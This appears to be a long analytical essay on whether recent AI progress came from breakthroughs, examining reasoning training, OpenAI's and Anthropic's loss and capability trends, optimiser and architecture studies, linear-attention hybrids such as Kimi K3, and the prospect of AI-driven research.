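Laboratories keep some valuable results private. According to the evaluation group METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would have as much reason to hide many small savings as one large one, so we can't tell from the redactions which it has.

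## Did the accelerations of 2024 and 2026 come from new breakthroughs?

AI progress seemed to speed up in 2024, when the best models began to improve faster on capability tests, and again in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures of a kind that laboratories used to keep private, which help to explain both changes. The first probably came from a breakthrough, reasoning training. The cause of the second is much less clear, and OpenAI may mostly have been catching up on delayed work.

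### The break of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take people. That length began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

April is an odd date, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, a preview of o1, until September. The method analysts use to find breaks may explain the gap. Suppose scores rise by 8 points a year, jump by 3 points in September, and then rise by 15 points a year. An analyst who fits two straight lines that have to meet will tend to put the bend where the later line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one. Here they cross in April, 3/7 of a year before September.

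Some of the acceleration may have had other causes, though. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in May and June 2024, had no reasoning training but scored about 5 and 3 points higher than April's GPT-4 Turbo. The margins of error are wider than these differences, so this is only weak evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break more formally. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of capability, and compared how well each curve predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly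 as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect. But the three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can easily check the answers. Progress on other tasks may have sped up less.

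### What reasoning training was worth

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes, so if it has to answer immediately, a hard problem gets no more calculation than an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because the model can read each step back and build on it. In reasoning training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the steps that led to right answers more likely. After enough problems, the model gets better at checking its work and abandoning failed approaches.

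In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this improvement. Ordinary models score higher with more pretraining compute, and the relationship is regular enough to extrapolate. By extrapolating, they found that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on graduate-level science questions and two sets of competition mathematics problems. They concluded that, at least on some tests, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer.

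Reasoning training is therefore right at the tenfold threshold for a breakthrough, as the transformer was in the 2024 study of language models. The estimate covers only subjects with checkable answers and leaves out the cost of running the model, which rises because a reasoning model writes much more text per answer.

The extra computation used for reasoning could eventually cancel the computation saved in training. Suppose the original model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and reasoning improves it as much as training with ten times the computation would. That saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each piece of text, writing one piece takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so 10,000 extra pieces of reasoning per answer take 2 × 10¹⁵. The extra computation would equal the saving after about 45 billion answers. That's a lot for a research project but not for a chatbot with hundreds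 of millions of users. However, few of those users ask questions that need so much reasoning, and developers can let the model answer easy ones briefly.

Another way to estimate the value of reasoning training is to compare models that are equally good at predicting text. In December 2026 Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

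| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, but o1 gained 15.5 points with almost no change in loss. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning training, because o1 and o3 may have had other improvements after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within a few months, as models began to write out their reasoning and laboratories used more reinforcement learning and let models use more compute for each answer.

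About 70% of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came with o1. The rest probably came from scaling up and improving the same kind of training. In this way, one invention can speed up progress for several years. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a laboratory's training compute and its share doubles every four months, it reaches 64% after two years. The share can't double again, so compute for reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The commenter dprkay suspects that laboratories are already close to this point (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

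### The same method at two laboratories

In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index one company at a time and found that the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast, and it then led the field for long enough that its trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled. Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI and took the lead.

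Many people saw Anthropic's acceleration as a new event and credited it to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests it could instead be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If so, someone who watched only the best score would see two accelerations, even though both came from the same invention.

For example, suppose Laboratory A improves by 8 points a year until it adopts a new method in year 0, and by 16 points a year afterwards. Laboratory B improves by 12 points a year until it adopts the same method halfway through year 1, and by 24 afterwards.

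| Year | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Best score | Gain in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 120 | 116 | 120 | |
| 0 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 8 |
| 1 | 144 | 140 | 144 | 16 |
| 2 | 160 | 158 | 160 | 16 |
| 3 | 176 | 182 | 182 | 22 |
| 4 | 192 | 206 | 206 | 24 |

The best score ends up rising three times as fast as it did at the start, although neither laboratory more than doubled its pace and nobody invented anything after year 0. The example exaggerates the difference between the laboratories' starting speeds to show the effect quickly. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's pace before its break was only a bit higher than OpenAI's had been.

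The biggest problem with this explanation is timing. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend accelerated. DeepSeek had released one in January, only four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic began using the method at large scale later. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning each quarter. A steep rise in that use shortly before late 2025 would be strong evidence for it.

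If reasoning training is responsible, Google, xAI and the larger Chinese companies should each show one acceleration of similar size, soon after scaling it up. If AI research agents are responsible, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, because it has good agents too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article on METR's work, reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026. This slightly favours nostalgebraist's view, though agents could have started to help later.

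Loss provides some evidence on the other side. Reinforcement learning barely affects it, so if reasoning training alone explained the acceleration, Anthropic's loss should have kept falling at its old pace. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, although less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore seems to have improved its pretraining as well.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while the growth of its training compute didn't speed up, so faster compute growth isn't the explanation. METR credits most of the change to AI's help with research, but it thinks that other factors, which the published version of its report doesn't name, probably contributed in late 2025. These could include reasoning training, a method unknown outside Anthropic, or hiring. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven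 researchers quoted in the report mention hiring as a major factor.

The size and shape of Anthropic's acceleration are also uncertain. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, the scores fit quite well with a jump in early 2026, when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models called Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from a larger model would not require an invention. METR rules out a jump with no change in growth rate, but the margins of error are wide enough that dprkay doesn't exclude noise as the explanation.

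### OpenAI's loss in 2026

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. Each model predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives a probability of about 40% to the piece of code that comes next, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47%.

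*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times, depending on how the lines are fitted.

The earlier line makes an uneven history look steady. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz points out that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So the sevenfold acceleration partly reflects how badly OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, almost twice the rate METR found before the break but only about a quarter of the rate after it.

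The loss and the capability scores also changed pace at different times. In 2024 OpenAI's scores rose faster while its loss stayed nearly flat, which makes sense because writing out reasoning doesn't lower the loss, as overfeed.news reports from Pachocki's post. In 2026 the loss fell faster, but the capability indexes didn't speed up. In an informal note summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers offer a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how well they use long answers and in how well they predict text, and both skills raise test scores. OpenAI's steady progress could then have come mostly from better use of long answers until 2025 and mostly from better text prediction in 2026.

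The fall in loss has four broad possible causes, and each could be tested with data that OpenAI has and outsiders don't.

| Possible cause | What would have happened | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | OpenAI trained much bigger models with known methods | Loss plotted against training compute |
| Data | The training text got cleaner, or included more code | Losses of models trained with old methods on new data |
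| Algorithms | New designs or training methods saved compute | Losses of models trained with new methods on old data |
| Measurement | The test favours recent models, or the units changed | Losses on several kinds of text, measured per character |

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the 13 models plotted against compute. If they all fell on one smooth curve, bigger training runs would be enough to explain the 2026 acceleration. If the newest models fell clearly below the curve, OpenAI must have found better methods or better data.

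Without that plot, we can't work out how large the improvement was, because nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect model could reach on this code. Suppose the loss above that floor falls with compute as it did for the small transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 7 times as much compute if the floor is zero, and about 130 times as much if it is 0.5. Training compute for notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, a rate that would exceed a 130-fold increase in less than four years. Those small transformers learned from web text, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the fall in loss doesn't require a breakthrough.

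The choice of test could also matter. Raschka's examples of the "fairly boring work" behind some gains in pretraining include deciding how much code to put in the training data. More code in the data would lower the loss on OpenAI's test even if the model got no better at predicting other writing.

The plateau might be partly an illusion. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new method produces 5% fewer pieces, each piece carries more information and is harder to predict. A real improvement from 0.91 to 0.86 would then appear as a fall from 0.91 to 0.905, which looks like almost no progress. This would make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that measurement problems produced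 the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

### A backlog or a burst of invention?

The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks publicly known events explain most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and then used its spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

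*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a mechanism that would explain the accelerations, though it addresses a different debate. It considers what would happen if AI companies agreed not to train models below a certain loss. Researchers would keep discovering better methods, so unused improvements would pile up, and a company that broke the agreement could advance very quickly. A company that can't get its large training runs to work is in much the same position, because it too accumulates improvements it hasn't used.

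The backlog accounts for both the long plateau and the steep fall, whereas a breakthrough in early 2026 would account only for the fall. Anthropic's figures also fit the backlog explanation. Its loss kept falling before 2026, and the fall sped up less clearly afterwards. Techkoll reports that METR thinks the backlog may partly explain why the two companies' curves look so different. Each company tests its models on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

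Even so, one of the accumulated improvements could have been a breakthrough. Two years of research might have produced dozens of small improvements, or one large one that OpenAI couldn't use until its big training runs worked. To know which happened, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI discovered each method and how much compute it saved on its own. If most of the methods date from 2024 and 2025, the rate of invention hadn't changed much by 2026, regardless of how the loss changed.

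Solving the practical problems of large training runs could have been enough to lower the loss sharply. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests that large models can make better use of messy text. If so, a laboratory that was suddenly able to train a much larger model might get more out of text it already had.

### Why "mostly algorithms" doesn't mean "many breakthroughs"

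Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Faisal notes that outsiders had assumed far more. This is important evidence against the view that AI improves only because companies spend more on each training run, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is constantly making big discoveries.

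One reason is that "dominated" describes a share, and a share can rise because the other part shrinks. Suppose that each year, better methods improve results as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would. If compute also grows fourfold a year, methods account for half of the progress, measured in logarithms. If compute growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year, their share rises to 77%. Methods now dominate, although researchers are discovering things no faster than before and overall progress has slowed.

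The category also includes cleaner data, more reinforcement learning, better engineering and the apparent compute savings from distillation, as well as new methods. dprkay suspects that distillation partly explains why Anthropic's smaller Opus models improved so quickly after Mythos appeared. The figure of 10²⁶ operations covers only most of the 2026 models, so a few may have been trained with much more compute and then distilled into the others.

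A laboratory can make rapid algorithmic progress by using someone else's breakthrough. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Seven of those ten points came with 3.7, the first of the three with reasoning training, five months after OpenAI had shown how well reasoning models could do. All ten points count as algorithmic progress for Anthropic, but for the field as a whole, the last seven were mostly the spread of an existing method.

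## Does the dominance of the transformer help or hinder the search for a successor?

The spread of the transformer is poor evidence of how often breakthroughs arrive, but it could affect how often they arrive in the future. A method that nearly everyone uses brings money, people and shared tools into a field, but it also gives those people a reason to keep working on that method.

### Money, people and shared tools

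In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described what they called general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor. These have uses in many industries, keep improving, and make research in those industries more productive. Better chips, for example, make new software worth writing, which gives chipmakers a reason to design even better chips.

The transformer fits this description well. FlashAttention was worth writing because thousands of laboratories were running the same attention formula. It made longer texts practical to process, which increased the demand for even more efficient attention. But the theory mainly predicts more inventions that work with the transformer, and those that make attention more efficient also make the transformer harder to replace.

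The field has grown. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received about 3,200 submissions in 2017, the year it published the transformer paper, and about 21,600 in 2025. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, now hosts over three million public ones, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Open source*.

Shared tools also make it cheaper to test a new idea. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small models that the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026, along with their training code and intermediate versions. A researcher can put a new kind of layer into a model like these without changing the rest. Fichtl and colleagues point to methods that convert a trained transformer to another architecture without training it again from scratch, so a rival design can start with much of what the transformer has learned.

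### Chips that suit one method

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. As chips become more specialised, unusual ideas become more expensive to try. The transformer suited the available hardware because it replaced the LSTM's long chain of steps with large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly.

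AI chips influence the design of the transformer's rivals. For example, Mamba-2, the successor to a 2023 state-space model called Mamba, uses a simpler update to run much faster on these chips. Fichtl and colleagues say this change made training far more efficient but slightly reduced what the layer can express.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could hold back text diffusion, which produces a whole passage and refines it repeatedly. The example doesn't quite fit, because most text diffusion models are themselves transformers. They use the same layers in a different way, so they benefit from much of the same hardware.

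The handicap can shrink quickly when a large developer adopts a new design. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and an unusual form of attention. Engineers at NVIDIA, AMD and vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, worked on support for the model before Moonshot released the weights, as vLLM (2026) describes. A university group with a clever layer and a small model couldn't expect that kind of help, so early-stage ideas are the most disadvantaged by the hardware lottery.

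### Crowded fields and narrow ones

In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans published a study of 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field grows, a larger share of citations goes to established papers. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many new papers turn to the ones everybody knows, which makes it hard for a new idea to gain attention.

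AI research is now large enough for this to be a concern. But the data end in 2014, and they show a correlation across fields, so something other than size could be responsible. Citations are also an imperfect guide to what researchers try.

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's eight inventors, makes a similar complaint. At a conference in October 2025, he said he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and argued that all the money and talent in AI had narrowed the research, because investors want returns and researchers fear being beaten to publication. He recalled that the transformer came out of lunchtime conversations and whiteboard sketches, without pressure from management. Jones has unusual authority on the subject, but he also has a commercial interest in this argument because he co-founded Sakana AI, a company that looks for alternatives.

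Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, thinks some narrowing in the range of methods is normal. He divides the history of a technology into basic research, scale-up and industrial application, citing the steam engine and the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia. Researchers try many methods in the first phase, few in the second and a moderate number in the third. He thinks AI is now moving from the second phase to the third, so the range should widen again. Hochreiter has a stake in the outcome, since he helped develop xLSTM, a rival to the transformer.

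Even if both are right about the narrowing, the number of people looking for a successor may have grown. Suppose the share of researchers working on new architectures fell from 10% to 2% while the field grew as much as NeurIPS submissions. About a third more people would still be working on new architectures than in 2017. Nobody has good figures for the real shares, so it's unclear whether the search has shrunk or has only grown more slowly than the rest of the field.

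### Why a better method might fail a small test

Laboratories can't afford to train a large model to test every idea, so most ideas have to succeed in a small model first. This works only if results in small models predict results in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, so a small test would have understated its advantage at large scale.

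A successor might match the transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP and have an advantage that grows in the same way. In a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would need about 2.5 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss, and most laboratories would drop it. At 10²² FLOP, it would need only about a fifteenth as much, which would make it a breakthrough by the tenfold standard.

A careful laboratory could notice this by testing at several sizes. The new method would need about 15 times as much compute as the transformer at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 6 times as much at 10¹⁷ and 2.5 times as much at 10¹⁸, an obvious trend. The two smaller tests would add only 11% to the compute used for the largest one. The scale barrier is therefore less serious than it first appears, as long as researchers can trust trends among small models. Experiments with changes to the transformer and its training give them good reason to be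 cautious about such trends.

### Most proposed changes fail

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer and tested them in models with about 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase that the study used. To rule out mistakes, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

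Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two gave a statistically significant improvement after correcting for the number of changes tested. The better of the two raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by 0.9 percentage points. The other made training collapse in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Among the promising changes whose models trained successfully at both sizes, the ranking at 1.2 billion parameters did not predict the ranking at 3 billion.

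One explanation is that the transformer was already close to the best design of its kind. Another is that these tests are too harsh on new methods, which might need different training settings to show their strengths. Neither study tuned the settings separately for each change, although Narang and colleagues tried to do so for one that had performed poorly.

Two ideas that failed these tests have since appeared in prominent models. One is attention residuals, which let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. They lowered the average score by 6.1 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but Kimi K3 uses a version of them. Raschka, citing Moonshot's technical paper, reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that they gave a small but consistent improvement and added about 4% to the cost of training.

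The other idea is to run the same layers several times. Narang and colleagues tested it in the Universal Transformer, which reached a loss of 2.40, worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.18. In November 2026, a new model, GLM-5.4, ran its middle 28 layers twice, according to Raschka's catalogue of open designs, *LLM Architecture Gallery*. NVIDIA and the developers of Inkling 2 Mini had similar ideas that autumn. The recent versions repeat only some of the layers and differ in other details, so the earlier test wasn't necessarily wrong, but abandoning the idea because of it would have been a mistake.

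### Optimisers that looked twice as fast

AdamW, for years the standard optimiser, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, its best-known challenger, treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix. It writes the average of recent proposed adjustments as

M = PΣQᵀ

where P and Q hold the directions of change and Σ holds their strengths. Muon then drops Σ and uses PQᵀ, so weak directions count as much as strong ones.

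Inventors of new optimisers typically claimed that their methods reached a given loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these optimisers with AdamW after carefully tuning every method. None was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion.

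Many of the original claims for new optimisers relied on comparisons with a badly tuned version of AdamW. In one widely copied setup, changing a single setting made AdamW up to twice as fast. Researchers who want to promote a new optimiser have little reason to spend weeks improving the old one, so the comparisons favoured the new optimisers even though people had had years to tune AdamW.

In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) found the same problem with a proposed improvement to Muon. The change seemed to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52, but by only 1.03 once both versions were well tuned. The remaining advantage grew with model size, but the largest model tested had only 15 million active parameters, so the trend may not hold for large models.

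Muon's shrinking advantage might also have been partly an artefact. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) traced the decline to weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small by pulling them towards zero. They replaced it with a rule that fixes the overall size of each matrix and of each adjustment to it. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more text to match the new version of Muon, and about 10% more to match the old one. The gap also widened with longer training.

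A trend across small models can be misleading if one setting is poorly chosen. If Muon's developers had trusted the trend from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, they might have given up on using Muon for large models.

The Muon optimizer first appeared in a blog post in 2024. By 2026 several leading laboratories had adopted it, including the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). Its adoption is a good counterexample to the fear that a crowded field ignores newcomers.

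Muon fell short of the tenfold standard for a breakthrough, however. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026), AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, and 2.01 times as much as an improved version of Muon. Some of the saving can also disappear in practice. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon learned more per step in image-generation models of up to 15 billion parameters, but each step took longer, so AdamW reached the same loss sooner for much of training.

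### Replacing attention itself

Standard attention stores a key and a value for every earlier position in the text, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which lets the network combine all those keys and values in one matrix, S, that never gets bigger:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

At position t, the network adds the product of the value v and the key k to the matrix S, then multiplies S by the query q to get the output o. The output is the sum of all the values so far, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S always holds 16,384 numbers, while standard attention would store 256 million for a text of a million tokens.

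Linear attention and state-space models are recurrent, like the LSTM, because they carry a summary forward from one position to the next. But their updates are simple enough for a chip to combine many of them in parallel during training, which isn't possible with an LSTM.

But a summary of fixed size can't hold everything. Entries with similar keys blur together, so these models can have trouble finding one exact detail in a long text. Newer versions use a delta rule. Before storing a value, the network checks what the matrix already returns for that key, then stores only the difference. This reduces the blurring, but the matrix can still hold only a limited amount.

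The search for a faster successor also faces a mathematical limit. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, studied tasks that require comparing many documents to find similar ones. Even a single-layer transformer can do this. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in computer science, they proved that any method whose computation grows clearly more slowly than the square of the text's length must lose some accuracy. Their result covers the worst case, so a faster model might still do well on the documents people actually have. But it suggests that, for some tasks, there may be no complete replacement for attention that needs much less computation.

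### Hybrids in the models of 2026

Many developers have therefore built hybrids, which use linear attention or state-space layers for most of the network and standard attention for the rest. This takes less compute than using standard attention throughout, and the remaining attention layers can still look up exact details.

Early results were mixed. The Chinese company MiniMax used a hybrid in MiniMax-Text-01 but went back to regular attention in a later model, M2. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, reports that linear attention seemed fine with ordinary prompts but was less accurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

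In October 2025, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot reported the opposite result in *Kimi Linear*. Their hybrid has three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. They say it was the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. With a million tokens of text, it produced answers up to 6 times as fast as full attention and used 75% less memory for stored keys and values.

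Nine months later, Moonshot scaled the design up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, in which 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention. SGLang, another project that makes software for running models, calculates that K3 stores 27 kilobytes per token, while the same model with attention in every layer would store 105 kilobytes. At launch, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first among open models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3 was also by far the largest open model, so it's unclear how much the hybrid design contributed to its ranking, but the result shows that linear attention can work in a model near the frontier.

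Of the 32 newest designs in Raschka's gallery in late November 2026, eight were hybrids of this kind. At least three of the eight were retrained versions of existing models, so fewer than eight of the choices were independent. All 32 designs kept some form of attention. The table compares four of the hybrids with two models that use attention in every layer.

| Open model | Linear or state-space layers | Attention layers | Memory per token (KiB) |
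|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter vision-language model | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Ling, 560-billion-parameter version | 63 | 9 | 10.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 | 11 | 11.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 | 24 | 33 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 0 | 43 | 8.5 |
| Meta's 816-billion-parameter model | 0 | 62 | 248 |

The last column also gives the total in gigabytes for a text of about a million tokens, so Meta's model would need about 248 gigabytes and Ling about 10. But ERNIE 5.5 Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, has no linear layers and does as well as the best hybrids on this measure, because it heavily compresses the stored keys and values. Developers have kept improving ordinary attention despite competition from linear attention, and these improvements may remove much of the reason to switch.

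Outsiders can't tell how common hybrids are among the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their designs. Several large open models in the gallery, including ones from Mistral and Tencent, have no linear layers, so the field hasn't agreed on hybrids yet.

### Replacement or refinement?

Most of Kimi K3's attention layers use linear attention instead of standard attention. But K3 still has the transformer's overall structure, alternating between layers that move information between positions and layers that process each position separately. It also uses mixture-of-experts and other techniques that developers refined on transformers. Murmann and Frenken's advice to treat a product as a hierarchy of parts is useful here, because attention has changed much more than the overall design.

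Hybrids also still depend on their remaining layers of standard attention, the transformer's central mechanism. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that when a hybrid looks for information in a text, linear attention helps to build the query, which determines what to look for, and standard attention does the lookup.

The measured gains also look more like refinement. A sixfold increase in speed on very long texts is valuable, but it falls short of the tenfold threshold and applies to running the model, not training it. The gain is much smaller on short texts because their stored keys and values take up little memory. Hybrids are best counted as a substantial refinement of the transformer. This classification also matters for the wager on whether transformers will still lead in 2027.

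In 2016 many people would have called recurrent networks with attention a refinement of the recurrent network, but a year later the transformer dropped the recurrence. If developers can keep reducing the number of attention layers without losing accuracy, today's hybrids may look like a similar halfway stage in a move away from attention. Ling already has seven linear layers for each attention layer, compared with three in Kimi Linear.

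The spread of hybrids suggests that the transformer's dominance helps some rivals and hinders others. Moonshot could replace one kind of layer and reuse almost everything the field had learned about training large models. Someone who wants to replace the whole design has to rebuild much of that knowledge and compete with attention that keeps getting more efficient.

### Leaving to look for something else

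Some well-known researchers are looking for a successor despite the transformer's dominance. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation in 2026. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese news article, Tworek used to believe that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last thing needed for AGI, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He now thinks the main problem is that models stop learning when their developers release them.

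A released model can use new information in its prompt, but it loses that information when the conversation ends. Developers can keep training the model on new data, but this takes many examples and can damage what it has already learned. Tworek wants an architecture with a third way of learning built in, so that a model can improve from experience without forgetting.

Anil objects that a transformer usually has no more than about a hundred layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can do per token. He regards written-out reasoning as a slow and expensive workaround. Models like GLM-5.4 partly address the limit by running some layers twice, a method their developers found without abandoning the transformer.

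Neither founder insists on abandoning the transformer completely. Anil says that an architecture has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real hardware. Core Automation has therefore put its architecture, optimisation and systems specialists on one team. This arrangement is a sensible response to the hardware lottery, but it also means that existing chips will limit what the company tries.

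Other companies are starting further from the transformer. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Zuzanna Stamirowska, the head of Pathway, says that transformers are poorly suited to handling time and learning from experience. Pathway has built a model with 150 million parameters that reasons internally instead of writing out its steps. Kimi K3 is nearly 19,000 times as large. Good results at Pathway's scale would justify a bigger test, but the optimiser studies show that an advantage can easily change even between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters.

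## Will AI systems that do research make breakthroughs routine?

The search for a successor to the transformer has so far depended on the number of people working on it and the compute they can get. That is changing because AI systems now do a growing part of the research at the leading laboratories. A laboratory with enough chips can add ten thousand copies of a model in a month, which is much faster than it could hire that many experts. This could make breakthroughs more frequent regardless of how often they happened in the past, so it is a better reason to expect frequent breakthroughs than the spread of the transformer is.

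### Harder ideas, more researchers

Research tends to get harder as a field matures, and this is the main force working against routine breakthroughs. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort kept rising across a range of industries, products and firms while each researcher achieved less. Doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Chips still improved on schedule because the industry kept adding researchers.

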